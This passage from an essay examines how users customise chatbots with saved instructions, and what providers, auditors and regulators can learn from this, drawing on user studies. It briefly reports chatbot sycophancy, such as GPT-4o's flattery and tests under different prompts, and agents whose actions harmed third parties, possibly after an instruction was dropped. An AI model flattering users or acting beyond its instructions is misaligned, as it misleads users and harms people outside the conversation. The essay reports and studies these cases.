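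Users of the university's chatbot may have been less alert to its mistakes. It carried the university's logo and warned about false information only on the login page, whereas ChatGPT shows a warning below the box where people type. But the university may also have set a lower temperature, which could have reduced the number of mistakes. The university had customised the chatbot, so people who write their own instructions might behave differently.

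Other users check answers often. Of the 36 graduate students Viana and colleagues interviewed, 31 verified answers with sources other than language models. But users can lose the ability to check. The doctoral student who used ChatGPT for statistics relied on it so heavily that they forgot how to set up a basic data table. Later they spent two hours trying to get help with a harder task and failed, because they didn't understand the task well enough to describe it. A saved instruction such as "check your code for errors" would not have helped this student tell whether the code was right.

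### What the provider learns

When users fix a chatbot's behaviour only for themselves, everyone else may still have the fault. Viana and colleagues found that 22 students had stopped using language models for particular tasks. One gave up asking for research papers after getting too many invented ones. The provider can see that this student no longer asks for papers, but can't tell from that whether the student gave up or no longer needs any. Some students also hid their use of AI from colleagues, which makes it harder to compare problems.

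Viana and colleagues argue that users' repair work masks the system's faults and stays out of its usage logs, but this is too strong for some repairs. When a student rewords a request three times, all three versions are in the conversation, and a provider could look for that pattern. The provider could not see a student checking the answer in a library.

Users who fix a fault with their own instruction may also be less likely to report it, even though they are the people best able to describe it. Suppose a fault annoys 50 users enough to complain, but 40 of them find an instruction that stops it and never report it. The provider receives 10 complaints instead of 50, and new users still get the faulty default.

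However, the provider also stores those 40 instructions. If thousands of people save some version of "stop agreeing with me", their settings are evidence of a problem that few would have reported. Clark and colleagues found examples of all ten problems on their list in just 128 instructions from Reddit. A provider would still have to work out what had gone wrong, because users usually write down the remedy, not the failure. Some instructions, such as a request for Australian spelling, may only reflect a preference.

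Ordinary users have also found faults that experts missed. In 2020, Twitter users posted photographs suggesting that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for bias before launch and found none. After the complaints, its researchers found a bias, and the company largely abandoned automatic cropping. In 2021, Hong Shen and colleagues named this kind of work "everyday algorithm auditing".

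In 2025, users objected to GPT-4o's flattery. Neumann and colleagues note that OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. This was the same kind of fix that users write for themselves, but OpenAI applied it to everyone.

In both cases, users made their complaints public. People who share prompts on Reddit do this to some extent, but only the author and the provider can see an instruction in a settings field. OpenAI says it uses custom instructions to improve its models, but we can't tell from that whether anyone looks for common complaints and corrects the default. Developers also rarely report systematic tests of their own system prompts, as Neumann and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a correction worked.

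### Testing the chatbot that people use

A researcher who tests a model without saved instructions or memories learns how the default behaves, but many people don't use the default. ChatGPT's menus offer seven styles and four characteristics at three levels each, which allows 567 combinations (7 × 3⁴) without any written instructions.

Many of these combinations probably differ very little, but some instructions change a model's behaviour a lot. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, the strict factual prompt made Gemini 3.8 Flash much less sycophantic but also much colder. A regulator who tested only the ordinary prompt would overestimate how much the chatbot flatters someone who has asked it for facts, and would not learn how cold it can be to them.

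To study this difference, Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 800 participants put test questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Answers to the same question could differ markedly between users' accounts, and between those accounts and a model that had no information about the user.

Testers can't cover every customized version of a chatbot, but they could test the default version alongside a sample of real instructions, as Clark, Bai and Mitra did with 65 instructions from Reddit. A representative sample would be harder to get. Instructions about someone's health or family may affect the answers most, but people have good reason to keep them private, and a regulator that collected them would create a new risk.

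Providers' own instructions are easier to examine. Neumann and colleagues report that some jurisdictions already require AI vendors to disclose system prompts. The 109 users they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted to know more about these prompts. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as making safety measures harder to get around, but they could still give auditors access without publishing everything.

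After a failure, investigators would also need to know which instructions were in the input when it happened. Without that record, the provider can blame the user's wording and the user can blame the model. Crawford, whom Ahmed quotes, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies say the algorithm did it. She wants audits that trace an agent's actions from start to finish and establish who was responsible. In Yue's case, such an audit could have shown whether compaction had removed her instruction.

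### How people change over a week

A test of a chatbot's replies also can't show how people change as they keep using it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's received no information about them.

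All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation did not speed this up. Everyone used a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the conversations and how much from getting used to the daily questions.

Personalisation did affect what people revealed. The number of personal details people shared rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But these people did not describe their conversations as more intimate than others did, so a survey of users would have missed the change. In an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues cite, personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, but had no measurable effect on their social and emotional health.

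After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. The questionnaire group felt as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with memories resembles a human adviser and so can more easily replace one, while a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine. This doesn't explain why the chatbot without personalisation had the same effect as the one with memories.

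An instruction to personalise may have an effect even when the model has no personal information. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group with the ordinary chatbot (d = 0.35 and 0.41, small to medium differences). During that session, the memory-based chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it differed from the ordinary one only in its system prompt, which contained instructions for tailoring its replies. People in all three groups became more willing to follow the advice over the week.

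Five days is short compared with the months a saved instruction can stay in force. The participants also didn't write any of the instructions themselves, so the study can't show whether people react differently to a chatbot they have customised.

### The case for user control

These problems don't show that providers should decide how everyone's chatbot behaves. Defaults also reflect somebody's preferences. Neumann and colleagues point out that system prompts express their writers' values, usually without evidence that users share those values, and users may want something different. A nurse who bans the advice to "consult a medical professional" may be tired of reading it at work, and one of Skjuve's participants deliberately made an AI colder.

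Someone else's instruction can easily look like a mistake. Nine of the 15 students in Viana's study who had not grown up speaking English argued that language models gave them a fairer chance in academic work. The student from Burma wanted to write in a Burmese style and have ChatGPT turn the text into something an international audience would accept. A writing teacher might regret the loss of the original voice, but the student knew about that loss and objected to the system that imposed it.

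The case for user control is weaker when an agent's mistakes harm other people. The executives in Lemkin's database and the people whose emails were in Yue's inbox had no say in the instructions Lemkin and Yue gave their agents. An enforced limit is easier to justify in such cases, especially one like Railway's delay, which inconveniences the customer only slightly and leaves the final decision with them.

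Protecting users from their own instructions is harder. Someone may tell a chatbot never to spare their feelings, then ask it for help months later after a death in the family. The chatbot could ignore the instruction, but that would also override the wishes of people who still want bluntness when they are grieving. It could instead reply gently once and ask whether the instruction should still apply. This leaves the choice with the user, although a person in distress may not want to discuss their settings.

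Users also set limits for themselves and sometimes want help keeping them. All but one of the 36 students in Viana and colleagues' study had such limits, such as not using AI for important writing. One student had a rule against using it for brainstorming but broke it when stressed and out of time. Viana and colleagues propose that software could hold users to limits they have declared, but leave the details to others. A limit that nobody could lift would take away the control it was meant to support. A limit that took a day to lift might have helped this student through the worst of the pressure or made them miss a deadline.
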